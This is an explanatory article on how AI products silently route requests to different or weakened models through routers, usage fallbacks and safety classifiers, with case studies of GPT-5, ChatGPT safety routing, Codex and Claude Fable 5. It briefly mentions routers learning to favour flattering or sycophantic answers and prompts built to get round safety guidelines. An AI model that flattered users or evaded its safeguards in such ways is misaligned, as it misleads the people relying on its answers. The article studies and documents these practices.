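# Silent model routing and substitution behind a single AI product name

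## How one product name comes to cover several models

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are each the name of an AI product that uses several language models. The company's software decides which model answers a given message, and sometimes a model the user did not choose answers without the user being told. This matters to customers because the price often depends on the model. It also matters to researchers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical scientist who relies on one model's advertised abilities and unknowingly collects results from a weaker one. The difficulty, according to the paper, is that the provider can see its models and machines, while the user usually sees only the text that comes back.

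A product name is the name a user sees or pays for, such as ChatGPT or GPT-5. A model is a program whose responses depend largely on its weights, a very large set of numbers produced by training. A snapshot is one fixed version of those weights, usually with a date in its name, such as claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929.

Companies build these names in different ways. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the short name claude-sonnet-4-5 points to the most recent dated snapshot of that version, while claude-sonnet-4-6, which looks similar, is a single fixed snapshot. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists the name chat-latest, which points to whatever model paying ChatGPT users currently get. OpenAI replaced the snapshot behind it in August 2026 and again in October. A program that calls chat-latest can therefore change models overnight even when the name is working as announced.

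The names in an app's menu are even less specific. In late October 2026, a ChatGPT user who picked "GPT-6" got GPT-6 Sol at most settings and GPT-6 Astra at the Pro setting, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. People on the free plan got GPT-5.6 Luna.

### From the screen to the answer

Suppose a pharmacist with a paid Claude plan picks Opus 5.5 from the menu, attaches lecture notes on plant poisons and asks for a one-page summary. This example is hypothetical, but it uses the real rules that apply to such a request. The request passes through the serving stack, which is all the software and hardware between a user's request and the returned answer, except the model's weights. The order of stages given here is simplified, because companies arrange them differently and some checks run again while the model is writing.

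The first link between a name and a model is the menu entry, which the company can point to a different model. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations automatically continued on GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4 Thinking or GPT-5.4 Pro, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*.

Then the software checks the account's plan, what an employer's administrator permits, and how much of the allowance is left. OpenAI states that a user on ChatGPT's $200 plan who exhausts the weekly limit for GPT-6 Pro moves automatically to GPT-5.6 Thinking. This is a fallback, in which another model answers because the chosen one was blocked, overloaded or past its usage limit. The fallback can be a model that users cannot select, as when OpenAI made GPT-5.4 mini the fallback for paying users of GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026. OpenAI also said that limits for free users of GPT-5.5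 might vary with the market, the state of the system, abuse-prevention rules and individual usage, so two people on the same plan could run out at different points.

A safety classifier also checks the request automatically and can trigger a block or a switch if it flags the request or account as risky. Anthropic describes its classifiers as smaller AI systems that watch for risky tasks and harmful outputs. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* lists toxicology among the areas where a "dual-use" request, one with both harmless and harmful applications, falls back to the less capable Opus 5. The check covers files, memory and web search results as well as the typed message, so the pharmacist's notes could cause a switch even though the message asks only for a summary. An innocent purpose does not rule out a switch. For another model, Fable 5, Anthropic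 set the classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knew were likely benign, as a safety margin.

Some AI products use a router, which chooses which model answers each request. People who pick a specific model may never encounter one, but GPT-5 users did. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chooses between them, all under one name.

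Once the software has settled on a model, a load balancer picks one of the many servers that run it. This step should leave the model unchanged, but under heavy demand a company may send the request to a less busy model instead. Cai and colleagues list this among the operational reasons for a switch. A setup mistake can also send a request to the wrong servers, which is called misrouting. InfoQ (2025) reported that this happened to some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 in August 2025. Many systems also use sticky routing, which sends a user's follow-up requests to the same servers as the first, so one wrong assignment can last for a whole conversation.

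The settings of the server running a model affect the result even when the weights are right. Anthropic runs Claude on several kinds of chip, and one of the faults that InfoQ described came from a compiler, the software that translates a program for a particular chip. The server may also hold a newer or older snapshot than the user expects. In June 2025, without changing the product name, OpenAI withdrew a snapshot of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content.

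The pharmacist receives text, perhaps with a label naming the model, written by the provider's own software. Programmers, who reach a model through an endpoint (a provider's address for calling one named model by program), get a similar label as a field in the response. Some endpoints are gateways run by resellers, which pass requests on to the company that runs the model, and a switch can happen there too. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives misconfiguration, cost control and misrepresentation as possible reasons for a switch at such a gateway.

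### Five causes of a switch

A weaker answer looks much the same whichever stage produced it. Looking across many requests helps to separate the causes, because it can show which factors make switches more or less frequent.

| Cause | What sets off the switch | What the switches should follow | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching difficulty | A router rates the question as easy or hard | The wording and complexity of the question | The GPT-5 router |
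| Safety | A classifier flags the content or the account | The topic, including text in attached files | Opus 5.5 to Opus 5 |
| Usage limit | The user exhausts an allowance | The user's own activity, until the limit resets | GPT-6 Pro to GPT-5.6 Thinking |
| Shortage of capacity | Demand exceeds the available servers | The hour, with many users affected together | Gemini Pro to another Gemini model |
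| Error | A bug or a wrong setting | Particular servers and the dates of software changes | Misrouted Claude Sonnet 4 requests |

In the Gemini example, from May 2026, Mohammed saw Google's app answer with the model labelled "Thinking" instead of Pro because demand for Pro was high (*Gemini App Gets New Thinking Levels and App Integrations*). Android Authority relayed similar reports from users who had selected Pro and got Flash, a lighter model. Programmers tend to get an error instead, which leaves no doubt about which model answered. OpenAI returns an error code to the calling program when a model is overloaded, and Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* says that overloads and rate limits come back as errors even for customers who have turned on automatic fallback.

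These causes overlap. When a free user's limit tightens because the system is busy, the cause is partly a usage limit and partly a shortage. A router can choose a model for safety reasons as well as by the difficulty of the request. In 2025, OpenAI used its router to move conversations that showed signs of acute distress to other models. Saving money is missing from the table, but it can motivate several of the causes listed there. A company that sent a random share of requests to a cheaper model only to save money would not fit neatly into any row. Cai and colleagues treat this as a threat that auditors should plan for, not as something they caught a particular company doing.

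Substitution means answering with a different model from the one the user chose or was told they were getting. The term does not imply wrongdoing. The pharmacist who chose Opus 5.5 and receives an answer from Opus 5 has experienced a substitution, even if a notice on the screen clearly says so. Getting the fast model on GPT-5's automatic setting is not a substitution, because that setting's function was to choose between models. Substitutions caused by errors are unintended, while the other four causes follow from rules that somebody wrote.

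### The same weights, run differently

Answers can also get worse without a change of model. The simplest way is to give the model less time to reason. In January 2026 OpenAI reduced GPT-5.2 Thinking's thinking time at two settings, saying users preferred faster replies. It also reduced a third setting, Extended, by mistake, and restored it in February. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) lists a change in reasoning effort among the causes of the complaints, though the model's weights had not changed.

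A company can also change how a model behaves by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions it places before the user's message. OpenAI did this in January 2026 to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. Anthropic's promise of fixed snapshots covers only the weights behind a model's name. The router, the safety classifiers and the "sampling logic" that turns the model's probabilities into words can still change, and Anthropic says such updates occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour.

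Quantization is a borderline case. It stores each weight with fewer digits, which saves memory and often makes the model faster. The rounded weights are not strictly the originals, and Cai and colleagues count an undisclosed quantized version as a substitution. Classing it as a change in how the model runs is more useful, because the company starts from the same snapshot and trains nothing new, but a customer who paid for full precision may reasonably consider it a substitution.

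Researchers trained text classifiers to distinguish four models from their quantized versions, using 10,000 outputs from each version of each model. Accuracy stayed around 50%, no better than chance. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier had distinguished different models about 98% of the time, and larger from smaller models in the same series about 80% of the time. Text can therefore help identify a model, but it carries much less information when the candidates are closely related.

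A single user has far less evidence than a classifier with thousands of samples. Models usually generate text partly at random, so the same weights can give a good answer to a question and then a poor one. A model's reply when asked its name is weak evidence, because it depends on the model's training and the system prompt, and either can be wrong. When Cai and colleagues asked models directly about their size or precision, fewer than 5% of the attempts succeeded. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a switch that affects only a fraction of requests as "invisible in any single response".

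Outside auditors therefore compare many responses statistically. The quality of such a test depends on its false-alarm rate, which is the chance that it flags an endpoint serving the right model, and its power, which is the chance that it detects a substitution. Changes in how a model runs mainly risk raising the false-alarm rate. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) warns that a new system prompt or sampling setting can shift the responses enough for a test to report a substitution that didn't happen.

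### How silent is a switch?

A switch is silent if the user does not see it at the response concerned, even if a policy document mentions the practice. Companies differ in how much they reveal and to whom, and four questions pin this down:

1. Is the practice disclosed anywhere?
2. Is each switched response labelled?
3. Can the user refuse the switch?
4. Can anyone outside the company check the label?

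Suppose the lecture notes on plant poisons did set off the biology classifier, and Opus 5 wrote the pharmacist's summary.

Anthropic discloses the subject areas in which it switches models and the model that takes over. It does not say what separates an ordinary health question from a dual-use one, so the pharmacist could know that switches happen in toxicology and still be surprised by this one.

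The response is also labelled, with a notice that the model switched and the name of the model that wrote the answer. The menu stays on Opus 5 for the rest of the conversation. The switch is harder for programmers to spot. If a classifier interrupts a model partway through a streamed answer, the start of the response has already named the model the customer requested, and the model that finished the answer is named only further down, according to Anthropic. OpenAI committed to less disclosure for its distress routing. In October 2025 it said that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active "when asked", which helps only users who already suspect a switch. Disclosure practices can also change quickly. In June 2026 Anthropic apologised for safeguards that had invisibly altered some of Fable 5's answers, and replaced those safeguards with a visible switch, as WinBuzzer (2026) reported.

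The pharmacist can turn off automatic switching in the settings, but a flagged request then pauses the conversation. Opus 5.5 will not answer the message as written, so the pharmacist can either edit it and try again or manually send it to a weaker model. Google's command-line tool for programmers also requires the user's approval by default before it changes models, though Google's *Model routing* describes a "silent fallback chain" for some small internal tasks, such as completing a prompt.

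The last question has the least satisfactory answer. The pharmacist can read the label but cannot confirm it, because the company that chose the model also wrote the label. There is little reason to doubt this label, since a company that wanted to hide the switch would hardly announce it, but a label that reports no switch would need checking.

If no classifier had fired and a faulty load balancer had instead sent the request to servers running Opus 5, no help page would cover the switch, the label might well still read Opus 5.5, and the setting that turns off automatic switching would do nothing. The pharmacist would get a slightly worse summary, and the fault would go unnoticed unless someone tested the endpoint from outside or an engineer spotted it in the company's records.

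## Working out what an automatic router is meant to do

A customer who picks Opus 5.5 and gets Opus 5 knows which model should have answered. A customer who uses an automatic setting hasn't picked a model, so they can only judge whether the router chose sensibly, and that takes some knowledge of how routers choose.

### The decision rule

A learned router reads the request before any of the candidate models has answered it. It estimates each candidate's chance of giving a good answer, then makes one deduction for cost and another for delay. The request goes to the model with the highest remaining score:

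$$\text{choice}(x) = \arg\max_m \left[\, p_m(x) - \lambda c_m - \mu t_m \,\right]$$

Here p is the estimated chance that model m answers request x well, c is the model's cost and t is the time it takes. The company sets the weights λ and μ, which determine how much cost and delay count against quality. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) uses this rule without the delay term, which can be added in the same way as cost.

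With just two models, one large (L) and one small (S), the rule becomes a threshold. The large model gets the request when

$$p_L(x) - p_S(x) \;\ge\; \lambda\,(c_L - c_S) + \mu\,(t_L - t_S)$$

The left side is the predicted gain from using the large model, and the right side is the smallest gain the company will pay for. If the company raises λ, more requests go to the small model, even though neither model has changed.

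In *RouteLLM*, Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024) built an early router that chose between a strong and a weak model, such as GPT-4 and the much cheaper Mixtral-8x7B. It estimated the probability that the strong model's answer would beat the weak one's, and called the strong model when that probability reached a threshold. The training data came mainly from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site's roughly 80,000 votes were spread across so many models that few votes compared any given pair. They therefore grouped the models into tiers and added some 120,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4, which cost about 700 dollars in total.

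Ong and colleagues reported that routing could cut costs by more than half without sacrificing quality. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) notes that this is the best case. When the router was set to recover half the quality gap between GPT-4 and the weaker model, it cut costs by a factor of 3.66 on a conversation test, but only 1.49 on school mathematics and 1.41 on multiple-choice exam questions. On the mathematics test, the routed answers scored about 87% of what GPT-4 scored alone.

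### A worked example

An invented example shows what a router can gain and lose. Suppose 1,000 requests arrive, 700 easy and 300 hard. A small model costs 1 unit per request and gets 95% of the easy ones and 40% of the hard ones right. A large model costs 10 units per request and gets 97% of the easy ones and 85% of the hard ones right.

| How requests are assigned | Right answers | Cost in units |
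|---|---|---|
| All to the small model | 785 | 1,000 |
| At random, 38% to the large model | 842 | 4,420 |
| By a router that misjudges one request in five | 896 | 4,420 |
| By a router that sorts easy from hard perfectly | 920 | 3,700 |
| All to the large model | 934 | 10,000 |

Perfect sorting sends the easy requests to the small model (665 right) and the hard ones to the large model (255 right). Sending everything to the large model would yield only 14 more right answers for another 6,300 units, or 450 units for each extra right answer. Moving only the hard requests from the small model to the large one takes 20 units for each extra right answer. The random row is a useful check on any router, because a router's predictions are worthless if it does no better than choosing at random while calling the large model equally often.

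Suppose the router breaks and always picks the small model. Right answers fall from 920 to 785. All of the lost answers are on hard requests, where accuracy drops from 85% to 40%, so someone who asks only easy questions would notice nothing. The company's costs fall by 73%. A working router with λ set above 0.05 would produce the same results, because the large model's 45-point advantage on hard requests would no longer justify 9 extra units of cost.

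### How well routers work in 2026

Real routers don't sort questions perfectly. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks with an "oracle", an imaginary router that knows in advance which models will get each question right. Even the best configurations were 10.6 to 29.4 percentage points less accurate than the oracle. The top five methods differed by only 0.22 points on average. One of the simplest methods, which looks up similar past questions and picks the model that did well on them, came within a tenth of a point of the best overall average.

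The researchers attribute the shortfall to routers learning mostly which models are good in general, and much less about which model suits a particular question. Questions that few of the candidate models could answer made up 16% or less of four benchmarks but accounted for 53% to 68% of the shortfall. As in the invented example, the mistakes cluster on the requests where the choice of model matters most. Expanding the training set to about 300,000 questions, along with larger text encoders and more thorough training, improved accuracy by only 1.24 points on average.

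The oracle is an unfair standard in one respect, because a model sometimes gets a question right by luck and no router could foresee that. Lu and colleagues tested how much this mattered on one benchmark by taking the majority result of ten attempts, and about 93% of the gap remained. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) found that several recent methods, including widely deployed commercial routers, did not reliably beat a simple baseline.

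Routing can be better than always using the biggest model. In the *LLMRouter* (2026) tests, always calling the largest model cost the most and gave mediocre results, because smaller models solved many of the questions it failed. No single router is best, since the ranking depends on how much cost matters. One method came first on general language tasks when only quality counted, but tenth of eleven when cost counted most.

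### What OpenAI built for GPT-5

GPT-5 included a fast model, which OpenAI internally named gpt-5-main, and a slower reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking. Each had a smaller "mini" version. Another option, gpt-5-thinking-pro, ran the reasoning model with extra parallel computation. Programmers could call the reasoning models directly, including an even smaller "nano" version, so the router mainly affected people using ChatGPT.

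The router chose a model based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and the user's explicit intent, such as typing "think hard about this" in OpenAI's example. The company continuously trained the router on when users switched models, how often they preferred a response, and measured correctness. OpenAI's description doesn't give the weights or the threshold, so an outsider can't use it to work out which model a particular question should have reached.

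Separately from the router's choices, a mini model took over once a user reached the usage limit, however hard the next question was. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) said that free users would move to GPT-5 mini at that point. For the 20-dollar Plus plan, BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models* reported limits of 160 GPT-5 messages every three hours and 3,000 GPT-5 Thinking messages a week. Messages counted towards the 3,000 only if the user had selected Thinking manually, not if the router had switched to it, which gave users a reason to leave the choice to the router.

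The training signals also affect what a router learns to favour. People may prefer an answer because it is quick, confident or flattering, and they often can't tell whether it is right. The router can learn from a user who spots a bad answer and switches models, but it gets no such signal when a user believes a wrong answer. OpenAI acknowledged at the launch that making a model less sycophantic can reduce user satisfaction, and its later cut to GPT-5.2's thinking time reflected users' preference for speed. A router trained on the same preferences could learn to favour the fast model on questions that need the slow one.

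Measured correctness should counteract this bias, but it is available only for questions with checkable answers. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), a survey, describes a method called Meta-Router, which tries to correct the bias directly by combining plentiful preference votes with a scarcer set of reliable labels. Dropping preferences altogether would create a different problem because, as *RouteJudge* (2026) argues, a benchmark score doesn't show whether a router's choices suit real users, who differ in how much they care about quality, cost and waiting. It is not publicly known how far GPT-5's router came to favour speed or flattery.

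### The launch on 7 and 8 August 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August and made it the default for signed-in ChatGPT users, replacing GPT-4o, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5. Users began complaining at once. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* describes users posting examples of GPT-5 making simple mistakes in mathematics and geography. The programmer Willison (2025) writes in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that the biggest complaint on Reddit's ChatGPT forum was the loss of GPT-4o.

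OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded the next day in a post that Willison (2025) reproduced. He said the "autoswitcher", his word for the router, had broken the day before and was out of action "for a chunk of the day", so GPT-5 "seemed way dumber". Axios summarised his explanation as some queries not reaching the reasoning model when they should have. That resembles the broken router in the worked example, although Altman didn't say how many requests were affected or for how many hours.

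The router's breakdown explains only some of the complaints. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o, so a working router would not have brought it back for the people who missed it. Altman's post also announced changes to the "decision boundary", the threshold that determines when a question goes to the reasoning model. If GPT-5 seemed better on 9 August, the repair, the new threshold or both could have been responsible.

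In the same post, Altman promised that Plus users could keep GPT-4o for the time being, that turning on reasoning by hand would become easier, and that ChatGPT would make it clearer which model was answering. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reported that OpenAI restored the model to the default menu for all paying users the following week, and that Altman pledged "plenty of notice" before any future removal. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, fifteen days after announcing the date.

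After the promise to identify the model, The Decoder reported that users could see which model had written an answer by moving the pointer over the Regenerate button, though they had to know to look there. The site also described a new menu with three settings. Auto kept the router, while Fast and Thinking let users bypass it.

### How ChatGPT stopped choosing

On 11 December 2025, four months after the router launched, OpenAI announced that it was "removing automatic model switching for reasoning" for users of the free plan and the cheap Go plan. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* quotes the release note. These users now got GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected reasoning themselves.

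Gizmodo's headline gives cost as the motive for the rollback. *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), a summary of reporting by WIRED, emphasises that the router had reduced the number of daily users, who preferred speed to better answers. It says that the share of free users using reasoning models had risen from under 1% to 7% because of the router. Both motives could apply, since slow answers from an expensive model can drive people away and cost more. OpenAI disclosed the change, though in a release note that many users would never open.

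Paying users kept automatic switching for another nine months, though it became less prominent. In March 2026, OpenAI moved Auto from the main list to a Configure menu and renamed it "Auto-switch to Thinking", according to a copy of the announcement in Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026). In August, OpenAI moved closer to its original plan of replacing the GPT-5 system with a single model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had begun to handle both quick replies and longer reasoning for Plus and Pro subscribers. On 14 September, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* announced the end of automatic switching from Instant to Thinking on those two plans.

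By late 2026, most people choose a thinking level themselves, from Instant up to Extra High where their plan allows it, and these levels run on the same model. For users who have the newest menu, the Latest option uses GPT-6.2 at every level. According to an October version of OpenAI's help page, Plus and Pro users could not change the level by asking ChatGPT to "think harder". A year earlier, OpenAI had used a nearly identical phrase as its example of how to steer the router.

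Automatic selection has survived in several corners of the product:

- ChatGPT can still switch models for safety reasons, including in some emotional conversations.
- The Business plan has a setting called Higher intelligence, which controls whether ChatGPT adds thinking while Instant is selected.
- Employers and universities can have workspaces with specialised medical routing, and older models there may still route requests for safety or personal finance features, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits*.
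- ChatGPT Voice can bring in GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra for searches and harder questions, although the user chooses which.

ChatGPT still switches users to another model when they reach a usage limit, though this has become rarer for free users. In July 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5 Instant Mini as the fallback for users who had used up their GPT-5.5 Instant or Auto allowance, and left it out of the menu. A month later OpenAI removed the limit on free text chats, subject to safeguards against abuse. It tells paying users who use up a Thinking allowance only that ChatGPT "may continue with another available model".

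OpenAI's documents disagree about which model free users get. The release note of 7 October 2026 lists GPT-6 Luna for Free and Go, while a later version of the help page, updated to cover GPT-6.2, still lists GPT-5.6 Luna. One page may be out of date, or the change may not have reached everyone. A free user checking for a substitution would first have to find out which page applies to them.

### Whether routing is worth it

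The strongest argument for routing is that most requests don't need the best model. In the worked example, perfect sorting keeps nearly all the right answers for 37% of the cost and answers easy questions faster. A company can pass some of that saving on through lower prices or higher limits. Routing also makes upgrades easier. In *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025), Robert Nishihara, co-founder of the AI company Anyscale, says a company can replace one model in such a system without disturbing the others.

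Altman called ChatGPT's old list of models a "very confusing mess", and a single automatic setting spared people from learning what o3 and o4-mini were for. But the menu of late 2026 isn't obviously simpler. To find GPT-6 Pro, an eligible subscriber has to open the list and choose "Latest > 6 Pro", because the option disappears when GPT-6.2 is selected.

However, a router adds a source of error that the user can't easily see. An answer may be poor because the model is poor or because the router sent the question to the wrong model. The remedies differ, because in the second case the same product could have answered well. Routing may also make a product inconsistent. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois who studies routing, suggested to Goldman that GPT-5 might send parts of one query to different models and combine contradictory answers. Jiaxuan You could not confirm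 this, and OpenAI doesn't mention it in its published description.

The company and its customers also have different interests. On a flat monthly subscription, the company pays for every call to the large model, while the customer bears the consequences of wrong answers, and the company sets λ. Competition limits how high the company can set it, since customers who get too many bad answers may leave. But a modest increase would not change any model's name or weights, and on an automatic setting it would not count as a substitution. For a firmer limit than competition provides, customers would need a commitment they could test, such as a minimum accuracy on hard questions.

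## Finding out whether certain topics or accounts get another model

A router that weighs quality against cost applies one rule to everybody's questions, while a safety switch affects only some of them, depending on what a person writes about or what the company's systems have recorded about the account. The switch can override a model the person picked by hand. OpenAI switched models in this way for emotional messages in ChatGPT in September 2025, and for accounts flagged as a cybersecurity risk in its coding tool Codex in February 2026. In June 2026 Anthropic weakened some of Claude Fable 5's answers without changing the model.

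### Emotional messages in ChatGPT

In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, published on 2 September 2025, OpenAI said it would soon route some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model such as GPT-5-thinking, whichever model the user had selected. It gave the example of a conversation showing signs of "acute distress". OpenAI said it chose reasoning models because, in its tests, they had followed safety guidelines more consistently and better resisted prompts designed to get round them. It gave no starting date and did not promise an on-screen notice of the switch.

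By late September, paying subscribers were complaining that ChatGPT kept moving them off GPT-4o and other models they had chosen. Nield reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that they couldn't turn the switching off and that it wasn't clear when it happened.

Users found the evidence in the technical data attached to ChatGPT's replies, which listed a model called gpt-5-chat-safety that OpenAI had not documented. Lex (2025), in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, examined 48 exchanges and published the raw records. Some of the messages sent to the safety model were harmless. In one, the user told the chatbot, which the user called Nexus, that something was "a welcome one". In another, the user asked how Nexus's views differed from those of the underlying language model. The most telling comparison was between two requests to condense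 an earlier reply. The plain request stayed with GPT-5, while the one that opened with "That's amazing, Nexus" went to the safety model.

These records are good evidence of which model answered, because OpenAI's own software wrote them, but weaker evidence of why that model was chosen. The two condensing requests differ in both the praise and the name, and the earlier conversation may also have affected the choice. Lex selected exchanges that had triggered a switch, so the collection can't show how often ChatGPT switched models for emotional messages in general. Lex also tested GPT-5's automatic setting, which existed to choose between models. For people who had picked GPT-4o, the strongest evidence of switching comes from OpenAI.

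In a post that Willison (2025) reproduced on 28 September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, acknowledged the "strong reactions to 4o responses" and said OpenAI had begun testing a safety routing system. When a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", ChatGPT might switch to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for such contexts. It chose the model for each message, so a user could get GPT-4o, then a stricter model, then GPT-4o again. Turley said ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked.

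Lex's accusation that OpenAI contradicted its earlier announcement goes a little too far, since OpenAI had given acute distress only as an example of when it would switch models. But someone who had read the announcement would hardly have expected a compliment to trigger the switch. The Decoder also treated Turley's wording as an extension of the original policy. It reported signs of another model, gpt-5-a-t-mini, which seemed to take over when a request might concern something illegal. OpenAI had not mentioned this in its announcement of 2 September.

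Turley described the routing test as a way to learn from real-world use before a wider rollout, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT*, and ChatGPT still switches models in some emotional conversations. OpenAI has since added safety summaries, short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can consult in a later chat. OpenAI says it keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. The summaries don't change the model, but two people can type the same message and get differently cautious answers because of what each wrote before.

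### Flagged accounts in Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for long programming tasks, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company rated "High" for cybersecurity, meaning that it might remove obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published the same day, told developers that automated monitors would look for suspicious activity, and that people doing security work might be affected while OpenAI adjusted the monitors. It did not tell them that an older model might answer instead, or estimate how many developers this would affect.

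A week later, a subscriber described such a switch in *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the discussion site Hacker News. The subscriber had been using GPT-5.3-Codex since the morning, but in the afternoon it became much slower and its answers had a "very different feeling". The subscriber turned on detailed logging and found that the server's record of a completed response listed the model as gpt-5.2-2025-12-11, a snapshot of the older GPT-5.2.

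The slowness alone would have proved very little. An early user had estimated in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, that the new model itself was about three times slower than its predecessor. The name in the log was far better evidence, because OpenAI's software had written it and it differed from the model the subscriber had selected.

OpenAI confirmed the practice. A participant in the forum thread quoted the company as saying that affected users could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by verifying themselves on a web page. OpenAI also said it planned to add notices throughout Codex to tell users when it was rerouting them. It had therefore started rerouting users before the notices were in place everywhere, and for a time those without the log had little evidence that it was happening.

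Some of the flags were probably mistakes. One reader who followed the dispute attributed it to a bug that had flagged innocent accounts and that OpenAI appeared to have fixed. If so, OpenAI meant to switch flagged accounts to GPT-5.2 but had flagged these accounts by mistake. Verification may not have fully solved the problem either, since a later comment in the Hacker News discussion reported that the switching had returned for a verified user.

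According to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), OpenAI had added a notice in Codex by April, and the response record still named the model. After repeated flags, OpenAI could send all of an account's requests to GPT-5.2, including those unrelated to security, until the user obtained approval through OpenAI's Trusted Access programme or the restriction lapsed. One banner that Vaughan quotes warned of "multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk" and slower responses, but did not mention that a different model might be writing the code.

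Vaughan collected complaints from developers who believed that OpenAI had flagged them wrongly. They had been writing login code, handling browser cookies or, in one case from April, cleaning up a user interface. These complaints show what kinds of work could cause a switch, but they don't establish an error rate, because people who were flagged wrongly are the ones with a reason to post.

OpenAI changed the procedure for GPT-5.6. Codex now holds suspicious requests while they undergo an additional check, and it lets the user decide whether to switch models.

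### Weaker answers from Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It uses the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, a model reserved for vetted partners, but with extra safety classifiers. If a request concerned cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or looked like an attempt at distillation (training another model on Fable 5's outputs), Anthropic's apps passed it to Opus 4.8 and told the user.

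Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that, at the launch, Anthropic said this visible fallback occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. But *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI saw refusals on nearly all its biology and cybersecurity questions. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored about 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked ones, and about 56% when Vals AI counted every block as a failure.

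These testers had trouble even when the switch was labelled. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded the change of model in a separate log entry but didn't mark the answer itself, so testers had to search the logs to work out which model they were scoring. Anthropic's own results also mix the work of two models. In its *System Card* (2026), the safety document published with Fable 5, the model scores 84.3% on a test of programming tasks, but in 20.9% of the attempts a classifier triggered a switch to Opus 4.8, which finished the task. Opus 4.8 scored 82.7% alone, and Mythos 5, without the extra safeguards, scored 88%.

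The system card originally described another safeguard, for requests about developing the most advanced language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing the chips they run on. Anthropic would limit Fable 5's effectiveness on these requests through "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning". It would not refuse the request or switch models, and the user would not see the intervention. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) preserves the original paragraph.

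Fable 5 wrote the weakened answers, so no other model was swapped in, and a label or log naming Fable 5 would have been correct. The check that exposed the Codex switch would have found nothing wrong. Checking only whether the product served the model it named would have missed that Anthropic had deliberately made the answers worse.

The practice became known because Anthropic had written it down. In a Hacker News discussion, *System Card*, a reader quoted the paragraph describing it within an hour of someone posting the document there. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the backlash began within hours of the release. The backlash was a response to the paragraph, and Goldman mentions no user who had detected the weakening from an answer. Anthropic deserves credit for the disclosure, but the paragraph was one of many in a 319-page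 document, and customers could not use it to tell whether a particular answer had been weakened.

Anthropic reversed the policy within two days. It apologised, saying it had "made the wrong tradeoff", and changed the safeguard so that flagged requests visibly fell back to Opus 4.8. It told Fortune (2026) that the restrictions did not affect the vast majority of coding and machine-learning work. On 11 June it rewrote the system card. The new version lists the change among its corrections and still records that early prototypes of the abandoned method had caused repeated reasoning failures in the model. Anthropic tracked these failures as a possible sign of distress in the model, and said the version it launched did not increase apparent distress.

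The visible safeguards kept changing. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on 12 June because of a US export order and restored it on 1 July with a new cybersecurity classifier, which flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding. In August, a narrower biology classifier cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, and the requests that still triggered it now went to Opus 5. A customer who asked Fable 5 the same question about a lab result in July and again in late August could easily have got answers from two different models, each with a correct label.

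### The rules in late 2026

In Anthropic's apps, the model that takes over a flagged request depends on the topic and the model the user chose, unless the user has turned off automatic switching. The table combines the rules in Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

| Topic of the flagged request | User chose Fable 5 or 5.1 | User chose Opus 5.5 | User chose Opus 5 |
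|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Dual-use biology | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | No fallback |
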